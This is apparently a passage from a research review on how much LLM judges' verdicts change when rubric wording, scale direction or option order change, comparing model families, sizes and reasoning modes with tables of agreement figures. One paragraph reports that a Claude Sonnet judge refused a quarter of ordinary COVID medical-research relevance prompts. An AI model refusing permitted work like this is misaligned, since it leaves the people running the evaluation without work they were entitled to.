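| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 (−0.060) | 0.560 (−0.168*) | 0.870 (−0.032) | 0.769 (−0.065*) |
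| Qwen3-14B | 0.888 (−0.042) | 0.576 (−0.204*) | 0.932 (−0.004) | 0.869 (−0.050) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 (−0.044) | 0.704 (−0.272) | 0.952 (−0.036) | 0.954 (−0.027) |

Agreement across wordings rose with every step up in model size on all four tasks. ΔJSS did not improve consistently, and Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from it that a fourfold increase in parameters brought no consistent gain. On relevance, for example, the middle model had the best ΔJSS and the largest did slightly worse than the smallest.

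The two results differ because the larger models were also much less noisy. On coherence, repeat agreement was 0.728 for the 8B model, 0.780 for the 14B and 0.976 for the 32B. On preference, part of the smaller models' noise came from unparseable replies, which made up 11% of the 8B model's output and none of the 32B's. On coherence, almost every reply could be parsed, so the noise was in the scores themselves.

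This makes the Qwen3 comparison weaker evidence for the no-trend view. The smaller models may be at least as sensitive to wording as the largest one, with their noise hiding it. The comparison doesn't show that size reduces sensitivity either, but it does show that someone who sends each prompt once would get the most consistent verdicts from the largest model. DeepSeek's V4 judges fit the same pattern. The Pro model agreed with itself across wordings more often than the smaller Flash did on all four tasks, but both were too noisy on coherence for ΔJSS to mean much.

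Meta's Llama models were less noisy, so their ΔJSS is easier to interpret. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't compare these models by size, but their results table makes it possible:

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.114 | −0.332 | −0.072 | −0.058 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.048 | −0.220 | −0.046 | −0.015 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.102 | −0.330 | −0.070 | −0.131 |
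| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.080 | −0.222 | −0.022 | −0.058 |

On every task, the 70B model lost less agreement than the 8B, and Maverick lost less than Scout. On coherence, the larger model in each pair lost about 11 points less. Scout and Maverick belong to the same generation and both use 17 billion parameters at a time, but Maverick draws them from a larger pool, with 128 "expert" sub-networks to Scout's 16. The 70B and 8B models differ in generation as well as size, so newer training may explain part of that gap.

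This evidence is limited. The four tasks use the same pair of models, so they are not independent tests, and the uncertainty intervals within each pair overlap on every task, though barely on coherence. On relevance, the 70B model's advantage also disappears if noise is included, since the 8B model agreed across wordings slightly more often (0.896 against 0.890). Still, all eight comparisons favour the larger model, which would be surprising if size were unrelated to steadiness in this family.

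Mistral's two general-purpose judges show the same pattern, with Medium losing less than Small on factuality, coherence and relevance. But size doesn't help with every equivalent change to a rubric. Kim and colleagues found that a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge handled reversed score numbering worse than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks.

These comparisons support a modest version of the invariance view. Within a family, the larger judge usually gives more consistent verdicts across rewordings of a short instruction. The relative contributions of lower sensitivity to wording and lower noise vary by family. Across families, size is a poor guide to consistency. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, lost less agreement on average than either Llama 3.3 with 70 billion or Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

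### Newer generations and higher tiers

The clearest improvement between generations is in Google's Flash models, which are its faster and cheaper tier:

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.100 | −0.298 | −0.058 | −0.027 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.016 | −0.062 | −0.012 | −0.019 |

The newer model was a little noisier on coherence, with repeat agreement of 0.902 against 0.986 for the older one, so noise may hide some of its sensitivity there. But its agreement across wordings was also higher on all four tasks (0.840 against 0.688 on coherence), so noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. The cause is unclear because Google changed many things between the two models.

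Sixteen judges had usable results on every task. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least agreement, at 0.027. Kimi K3, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Flash and Qwen3.6-Flash came next, and all of them are recent. The older Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were near the bottom. The main exception is Llama 4 Scout, which came last, at 0.158, despite being newer than several other judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion from this ranking because newer models also differ in developer, size and training. Those differences do make it unclear why newer judges did better, but someone choosing between an old judge and a new one, with no other information, would probably do better with the new one.

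Anthropic's three tiers differ much less. On factuality, ΔJSS was −0.044 for Haiku 4.5, −0.038 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.030 for Opus 4.7, differences too small to rely on. On coherence, Sonnet did best (−0.162), followed by Opus (−0.180) and Haiku (−0.206), and Opus had the lowest agreement across wordings, at 0.736. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because Opus does not accept a temperature setting and ran at Anthropic's default, while the other judges ran at zero.

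On the relevance task, Sonnet refused 25% of the prompts, which are about medical research on COVID, and gave unreadable replies to 22% of the rest. Opus refused 5% and Haiku none. Sonnet's ΔJSS of −0.158 on this task is therefore weak evidence of how wording affects its judgments. A rewording can also change whether a judge answers at all, and an experimenter who drops refusals will miss this effect. The comparison of tiers has no preference results for Sonnet or Opus because the experimenters ran out of API credit.

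Higher-tier or newer judges aren't reliably less noisy. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared 80 pairs of answers ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google's higher tier, departed from its usual verdict in 6% to 8% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's lowest tier, did so in about 3%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found similar rates for two generations of small OpenAI judges, 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It deliberately used closely matched pairs, which raise the rate for any judge.

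There is some evidence that recent judges ignore other irrelevant changes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language models they tested hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. But swapping answers doesn't change the instruction, and a developer can train a judge specifically not to prefer the first answer. Training against every possible rewording of a rubric is much harder.

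### Gaps in JudgeSense, and a second test

JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models because Bellibatlu and colleagues could access them only through a subscription harness that hides its settings. It also includes few flagship models. They dropped three because of cost and withdrew Gemini 3.1 Pro because running it on the free allowance would have taken 16 days. The evidence on size therefore comes mostly from small and mid-sized judges and does little to show whether today's strongest models are steadier than the tier below.

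Nobody independently checked whether the 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent, which is the other important gap. Most pairs look equivalent, but within some, reading difficulty differs by almost four school grades, and one relevance instruction puts the query near the beginning while another puts it near the middle. A preference judge may also see some difference between the "better" response and the "stronger" one. If stronger judges notice such differences more often, the test is biased against them.

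*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) partly fills both gaps. It tested five judges, including two OpenAI models, on five wordings of each instruction across 12 datasets. Three people rated whether each pair of wordings described the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100. Ten annotators also graded answers under the same wordings, and their verdicts changed much less from one wording to another than the models' did.

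The results use Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement and is 1 when verdicts always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. It was 0.80 for the human annotators and 0.89 for the judges when they saw identical prompts at a temperature near zero. Under reworded prompts it fell to 0.47 for Kimi K2.5, 0.44 for gpt-oss-120B, 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.33 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

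The smallest judge came last, but this is weak evidence about size because there was only one model from each family. Scores also varied much more between tasks than between judges. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.85 when checking whether answers were correct, the highest of the five, and 0.15 when deciding whether a conversation was interesting, the lowest. Subasic and colleagues report a single noise figure for all five judges, so a low score could mean that a judge is sensitive to wording or just that it is noisy.

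Ordinary noise can also be large. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between runs of the same prompt fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about as low as the 0.40 average for reworded prompts at near-zero temperature. For a judge run at such a setting, lowering the temperature may improve consistency as much as finding a judge that ignores wording.

The study also compares GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 by measuring how often the two models agreed with each other. They agreed often on factual questions and rarely on summaries. Two judges can disagree while each is perfectly consistent, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 is more consistent than GPT-4o. It therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that more powerful models don't solve the problem.

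### When the prompt changes in content too

Two more studies from 2026 compare how sensitive different judges are to their prompts. Both change the content of the instructions as well as the wording, so neither cleanly isolates the effect of wording.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges check whether long research reports and records of coding agents' work met specific criteria. People had already labelled the correct verdicts. The researchers also gave six of the judges two modified prompts. The "flexible" prompt told them to accept equivalent wording in the work, and the "strict" one told them to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The researchers concluded that weaker models are more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

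The study's clearest pattern is on the coding tasks. The table shows each judge's accuracy on all the coding cases under the default prompt, and how many points its accuracy changed under the modified prompts on a sample of those cases. Accuracy gives equal weight to cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

| Judge | Default accuracy | Change, strict prompt | Change, flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
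| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The two weakest judges and the strongest all changed a lot, while the judge that changed least was in the middle. The direction of the change was more clearly related to strength. The strict prompt helped the two weakest judges and hurt the three strongest. A plausible explanation is that the prompt corrected weaker judges that had been too lenient, but made stronger judges too strict because they had not been lenient to begin with.

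These changes are much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same judge, which was typically about a point or less. But they may still depend heavily on a few cases. Only 145 of the 843 coding cases in the full benchmark should fail, and the prompt comparison used a fifth of the benchmark. That leaves about 29 cases that should fail, or around seven in each of four categories. Changing the verdict on one of them could move a judge's overall accuracy by nearly two points.

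The strict prompt also changes the meaning of the instruction, so a small change in accuracy under it isn't necessarily a good sign. The flexible prompt is closest to an equivalent rewording on the research reports, where the default prompt already told judges to accept different phrasing. Accuracy there changed by 2.5 points or less for every judge. The largest changes were for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the six judges on those reports, and GLM-5.1, the second strongest. This is only a rough indication that strength made no difference, because verdicts can flip in both directions and leave accuracy unchanged.

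*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays under 27 prompts each. The prompts varied in how much of the marking rubric they included, what they said about the usual spread of marks, and whether they told the judge to reason through its mark first. Differences between prompts explained 2.0% of the variation in Gemini's marks, 1.2% in Claude's and 0.4% in GPT's. Differences between essays explained far more. But a prompt that shifts every mark by two or three points can make a judge less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, and the worst prompt at each of the three universities did that.

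Gemini 3 Flash is the only one of the three judges from its developer's cheaper tier, so the order fits the idea that stronger judges are steadier. But it could equally reflect differences between Google's models and the others, since the study has only one judge from each developer. Rubric detail accounted for 57% of the differences in accuracy between Gemini's prompts and had no significant effect for GPT or Claude. This might mean that Gemini was the least steady judge, or that it made the most use of the rubric.

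## Renumbering the rating scale: words or numbers

The judges in JudgeSense lost the most agreement on the task with a five-point scale. A judge can go by the description of each score or by the number, and the choice usually makes no difference because people almost always give the best work the highest number. Kim and colleagues separated the two by reversing the scale. Their ordinary rubric runs from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", and their reversed rubric runs from 1 for "excellent" to 5 for "very poor", with the same criterion. This is an equivalent rewording because a judge can express the same opinions on either scale.

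To compare the two, the experimenters map each reversed score s back to the ordinary scale as 6 − s (or 11 − s on a ten-point scale). Suppose a summary deserves the second-best score:

| Judge | Ordinary scale | Reversed scale | Mapped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the words | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Follows the number | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The first judge's verdict is unchanged. The second still uses 4 as a good score, so its rating appears to change by two points after mapping. A summary that deserves a 3 doesn't distinguish the two judges, because 3 maps to itself.

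Unlike paraphrasing the rubric, this test exposes a judge that ignores the rubric and grades by habit. It misses a judge that always answers 3 and one that picks scores at random, but the random one is easy to spot because its scores vary when it grades the same response again.

### Seven judges on two scales

Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks at temperature zero. Each judge scored every answer with the ordinary rubric, with the reversed rubric, and then with the ordinary rubric again. The deficit is

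deficit = repeat agreement − agreement across directions

which is excess sensitivity under another name. Agreement means exactly the same score, so a one-point slip counts as much as a complete reversal. Every prompt told the judge to write out its reasoning before the score, so snap answers can't explain the deficits.

SummEval consists of news summaries, BiGGen-Bench gives each question its own rubric, and MT-Bench uses conversations and a ten-point scale. JudgeBench has answers that are verifiably right or wrong, and RewardBench covers helpfulness and safety.

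| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
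| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 cases. Kim and colleagues treat 0.02 as the smallest difference that matters in practice. The deficit exceeds that threshold in 30 cases, and in 25 of those the confidence interval also excludes zero. Deficits on MT-Bench aren't comparable with the rest because its ten-point scale leaves more room to disagree.

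The judges still mostly followed the words. A judge that followed the numbers alone would give matching scores only on items it scored 3. Even gpt-4o-mini, which has the largest deficit on SummEval, gave matching scores about 65% of the time.

Raw agreement across the two directions ranks the judges differently than the deficit does. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself on 0.808 of scores and gpt-5.4 on 0.819, the two highest figures among the seven judges. When the prompt stayed the same, Gemma agreed with itself on 0.977 of scores and gpt-5.4 on 0.862, so their deficits are 0.169 and 0.042. Gemma's deficit is the second largest of the seven. On MT-Bench, Gemma has both the highest raw agreement and the largest deficit.

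Noise makes some of the small deficits hard to interpret, as it did in JudgeSense. For example, gpt-5.4 has a deficit of zero on JudgeBench, but its repeat agreement there is only 0.733.

The effect also depends on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the source article supports a summary's claims) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge's verdicts are more stable when it can check an answer against something external. That would fit the idea that rewording mainly changes verdicts on unclear items, but there are exceptions. The judge gpt-5.4 had its largest deficit on consistency, and on BiGGen-Bench, safety was the second most affected capability overall despite having fairly explicit criteria.

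### Does strength help?

Kim and colleagues conclude from the two Qwen3.5 judges, whose deficits are close, that scaling up doesn't help. The smaller model's deficit is lower in four comparisons, by 0.011 to 0.030, and the larger model's is lower in one, on JudgeBench, by 0.033.

The four gaps in the smaller model's favour are between 0.011 and 0.030, and the one gap in the larger model's favour, on JudgeBench, is 0.033.

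The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, isn't clearly the stronger judge either. It uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, while the 27B model uses all 27 billion. With a single ordinary pass, the 27B model also matched human ratings or benchmark labels slightly better on four of the five benchmarks. The comparison is good evidence that total parameter count is a poor guide to a judge's sensitivity, but little evidence about judges that are stronger in other ways.

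The step from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5-mini looks much more encouraging. The deficit falls on four benchmarks, from 0.249 to 0.042 on SummEval and from 0.242 to 0.008 on BiGGen-Bench, and rises on RewardBench. Part of this is noise, because gpt-5-mini repeats itself less reliably:

| SummEval | Agreement across directions | Repeat agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |
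| gpt-5-mini | 0.755 | 0.796 | 0.042 |

About half of the fall in the deficit comes from better agreement across directions and the rest from worse repeat agreement. Agreement across directions still rose by 8 to 10 points on all four benchmarks where the deficit fell, so the newer judge was more consistent there. The cause is unclear because gpt-5-mini is both from a newer generation and reasoning-trained.

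The higher-tier gpt-5.4 has a smaller deficit than gpt-5-mini on only two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Its deficit is the same on SummEval and larger on BiGGen-Bench and MT-Bench.

Some of these differences are based on very few answers. The open-weight judges scored the full benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues give a sample size for only one commercial run, in which gpt-4o-mini gave 1,413 scores for summaries of 30 SummEval articles. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, most of the commercial models' figures are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 answers per judge. If so, the rise on RewardBench from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5-mini is three answers, from a net four to a net seven. On BiGGen-Bench, gpt-5-mini's deficit of 0.008 has a confidence interval that reaches up to 0.100.

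The SummEval improvement is better supported. In a second analysis of gpt-4o-mini's SummEval scores, the interval around its deficit was 0.21 to 0.29. That analysis also repeated the reversed prompt and found the judge slightly noisier on the reversed scale, with repeat agreement of 87%, compared with 90% on the original. Averaging the two baselines lowers the deficit only from 0.252 to 0.234.

Gemma-4-31B is the best evidence for the no-trend view. It has the largest deficit of the four open-weight judges on every benchmark here, which neither its accuracy nor its steadiness under paraphrase would have predicted. It agreed with human ratings on SummEval better than the other three did, and it was the third steadiest of 16 judges in JudgeSense.

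### Is reversal a fair test of wording?

Few people would write a rubric in which 1 is the best score and 5 the worst. School marks, star ratings and most of the rubrics in a model's training data run the other way, so a judge has to override a strong convention as well as understand the new words. It might conclude that an answer is "excellent" and still write 5, because 5 is usually the top score. Reversal is therefore better seen as a stress test than as a typical rewording, and the deficits it causes shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of ordinary paraphrases.

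Larger models used to be worse at this kind of override. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for example "Redefine π as 462", and then asks for its first digit. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance. The hypothesis behind the task was that larger models are more confident in the usual meaning and so less able to set it aside.

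The strongest current models no longer have this problem, at least on simple questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, reused 1,244 of these items. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues tested no judge from the GPT-6 generation, which might well have smaller deficits. But keeping a reversed scale in mind while grading a long answer is harder than answering a simple question, such as what the first digit of 462 is.

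The prompts may also have made the test harder. The ordinary version tells the judge to assign 5, the "top score", only when it is hard to find any flaw. Kim and colleagues describe the two versions as identical apart from the score scale, so it is unclear whether they also changed this line. If they didn't, the reversed prompt contains contradictory instructions, and some of the deficit comes from judges having to choose between them.

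The convention is unfair, but it is useful for testing whether stronger judges are less sensitive to rubric wording. A judge gains nothing by ignoring the text here, so a small deficit combined with high repeat agreement is evidence of both invariance and attention to the rubric. None of the seven judges clearly achieved this combination across the five benchmarks.

### Averaging the two directions

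As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer on both scales, converting the reversed score back to the original scale, and averaging the two. Whether this works depends on why the scores differ.

Suppose a judge would give an answer a score of q, but a bias toward high numbers adds b to every score it gives. On the ordinary scale it gives q + b. On the reversed scale it gives 6 − q + b, which converts back to q − b. The two scores average to q, so the bias cancels.

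Judges do prefer some numbers to others. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) asked five models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce 1, though the pattern differed on a 1-to-5 scale. Describing the grading task in the prompt changed the preferences considerably, so an experimenter can't measure a judge's preferences once and apply the same correction to every task.

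Averaging does not fix a judge that goes by convention. The second judge in the first table scored the summary 4 on both scales, which averages to 3 after mapping. If it scored every item the same on both scales, every average would be 3, regardless of the item's quality.

Averaging scores from the two directions produced modest gains over a single ordinary pass. Agreement with human ratings improved in 13 of 14 cases, and accuracy on the three pairwise benchmarks improved in 17 of 21. For gpt-4o-mini on BiGGen-Bench, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.356, though the interval around that gain includes zero. Some of the improvement may not come from using both directions, because averaging any two passes reduces noise and half-point averages break ties between answers.

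Kim and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving each method two passes. For the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks, they compared one ordinary and one reversed pass with two ordinary passes and with two reversed ones. Mixing directions didn't clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, mixing was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary passes but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Gemma was therefore about 2.7 points more accurate on the reversed scale than on the ordinary one, so its large deficit on RewardBench can't be explained simply by the reversed scale being unusual.

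Averaging removes the need to choose a direction, a choice that can change the ranking. On BiGGen-Bench, which of the four systems ranked first depended on the direction of the scale when gpt-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120B was the judge. The other five judges ranked the systems identically in both directions, even though some of their individual scores changed. A developer who only wants a ranking may not need to score in both directions, but one who uses individual scores as rewards has more reason to do so.

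### Changing the order or the labels

Gentler changes to a scale leave the convention alone. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept 5 as the best score but listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, or in random order. They also replaced the numbers with letter grades from E to A or with Roman numerals. Five judges scored answers from four benchmarks at temperature zero. These are the percentages of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench:

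| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more powerful judges tend to be more robust, and recommend choosing one to reduce the bias. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32B judge changed fewer scores than the 8B in 13 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and rubric change, and tied in one. But with Roman numerals on MT Bench, the 32B judge changed 52% of its scores and the 8B judge 40%. The trend is weaker across families. When the descriptions came in random order, DeepSeek-V3 changed 39% of its scores on Vicuna Bench, more than any of the smaller judges.

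The study has no repeat baseline, which seriously weakens the Qwen3 comparison. Qwen3-8B was much noisier than the 32B model in JudgeSense, and a similar difference in noise here could account for the whole gap between the two models.

The table allows a rough check, because noise should affect all four columns about equally. Switching to letter grades changed 30.5% of the 8B judge's scores, so noise probably accounts for no more than that. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 changed 46.2%, which leaves at least about 16 points that noise doesn't explain. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 3.5 points for the 32B judge, but the true figure is much higher if that judge was as repeatable as in JudgeSense. The 8B judge was clearly sensitive to order, and the 32B judge may have been too.

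Li and colleagues also tried adding a model answer worth a 5, which gives the judge new information instead of rewording anything. On BiGGen Bench, this changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, about twice as many as any reordering or relabelling did. It changed 36.5% of Qwen3-8B's scores, fewer than reversing the list of scores did. GPT-4o therefore distinguished changes of content from changes of format much better than Qwen3-8B did, as a steady and responsive judge should. The pattern is less consistent across all five judges, and on another benchmark, FLASK, Mistral-Small responded to the model answer more than GPT-4o did.

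These flips don't necessarily make a judge less accurate on average. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's verdicts on BiGGen Bench, but its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584.

A later experiment on order gives a cleaner comparison of sizes. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated a five-point rubric as a multiple-choice question and asked whether judges favour options by their place in the list. They scored each answer under ten orderings, arranged so that every score appeared in every position twice. A judge that follows the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, the judges chose the first and last positions this often:

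| Family | Smaller judge (first / last) | Larger judge (first / last) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 27.8% / 16.8% | 20.3% / 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 20.9% / 23.7% | 18.4% / 22.9% |
| Gemma-3, 12B and 27B | 21.6% / 24.3% | 11.5% / 31.4% |

The larger gpt-oss judge had almost no preference, while the larger Gemma judge had a much stronger one than the smaller Gemma judge. Xu and colleagues say that the strength of the bias depends on the model's family, not its size. In their figures, though, size seems to matter a good deal within two of the families, but in opposite directions. Either way, a buyer can't assume that the bigger model has less of this bias.

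Reordering the list alone changed which answer the judge rated highest for 15% to 41% of prompts, which matters when those answers are used to train a model. Averaging over ten orderings gave better agreement with human ratings than averaging over ten repeats of the usual order in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Random orderings worked about as well as balanced ones, and for judges that benefited, the first three orderings gave roughly two thirds of the gain.

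## Whether reasoning makes a judge steadier

Judges that reason before giving a verdict are usually more accurate on hard items, and they change fewer verdicts when the two answers swap places. It is less clear whether reasoning also makes them less sensitive to rubric wording, because most experiments on reasoning keep the rubric fixed and change something else. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the judges always reason, and their verdicts still change with how the scale is numbered and how much detail the prompt contains.

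### Turning thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). For the largest model, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as not thinking. Showing the non-thinking judge seven worked examples instead took about eight times as much and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. Even with thinking on, the smallest model stayed below 50% on two of the four categories.

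Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. Averaged over six tests, none of which changed the rubric, the judge kept its verdict about 85% of the time without thinking and 91% with it. The tests included swapping the two answers, inserting a misleading cue such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, attaching an identity to an answer, adding an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, and making the worse answer longer.

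The experimenters sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 and did not report how often the judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt in each mode, so some of the difference may be noise. The irrelevant sentence gives a rough estimate of that noise, changing 10.8% of verdicts without thinking and 6.2% with it. The claim about majority opinion changed 13.4% and 8.2%, which is 2.6 and 2.0 points more. That extra effect is similar in the two modes, so most of the benefit of thinking was in changes that an irrelevant sentence also caused. Swapping the answers is better evidence that thinking helps, because its effect beyond that of the irrelevant sentence fell from 5.8 points to 2.5.

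The results by category suggest why the thinking judge was steadier:

| RewardBench category | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Same verdict after irrelevant sentence, off | Same verdict after irrelevant sentence, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 84.4% | 96.6% |

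Thinking made the judge much steadier and more accurate on maths and code, but did little for either on ordinary chat. We would expect this pattern if thinking mainly makes items clearer to the judge, which widens its margins, and does less to reduce how much irrelevant text sways it. Four categories are too few to establish that. If this explanation is right, thinking should help with a reworded rubric when the judge can work out the answer by checking, and help much less when the criterion is a matter of taste.

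These results also may not carry over to rubric wording, because in all of these tests the right response is to disregard something. A judge can do well by trusting its own view of the answers and paying little attention to the rest of the prompt, but with a reworded rubric it has to recognize the same requirement in different words. The cue tests don't show whether thinking made the judge better at reading its instructions or just more confident in its own opinion.

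Jayarao and colleagues tested non-thinking judges with and without a rubric. On safety, the rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% when it used thinking without the rubric. The safety rubric describes a correct refusal and penalizes refusing harmless requests, a policy that a judge can't be expected to work out by thinking harder. The rubric also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but it slightly lowered the smallest judge's accuracy. These results are evidence about the effect of adding a rubric, not about sensitivity to its wording, because adding one changes the content of the prompt.

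A second set of comparisons is less favourable to thinking. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without thinking on three benchmarks, again without changing the rubric's wording. Thinking improved accuracy most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the judge worse. It also took more computation than the figures above suggest. On three sets of preference data, the 4-billion-parameter judge used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens with thinking as without it.

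Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases where the two modes disagreed. Always picking the right mode would be more accurate than using either one throughout, but this potential gain shrank as the models grew, because the larger ones were already more accurate without thinking. The benefit of thinking itself need not shrink with model size. In the comparison by Jayarao and colleagues, thinking improved accuracy by about the same amount at every size.

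In individual cases, thinking helped when a judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a proof, and was redundant when the better answer was obvious. It did harm when the judge brought in considerations unrelated to the task. Such a judge could also read unintended requirements into a rubric. For example, if it were told to pick the "stronger" answer instead of the "better" one, it might reason at length about what "stronger" means and arrive at a new criterion. Thinking could therefore make a judge steadier on some rewordings and less steady on others.

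### Explaining before deciding

Having a judge explain its verdict before giving it is a form of reasoning that takes less compute. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested what happens when the judge skips this explanation. Their SAGE benchmark has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. The six answers in the easy set come from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are much closer in quality.

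SAGE measures two kinds of consistency, neither of which involves changing the rubric. The first is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts, so at least one would have to change.

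The table shows the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts for eight of the thirteen judges, first with a prompt for an explanation and then with a prompt for the verdict alone.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 10.6% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
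| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

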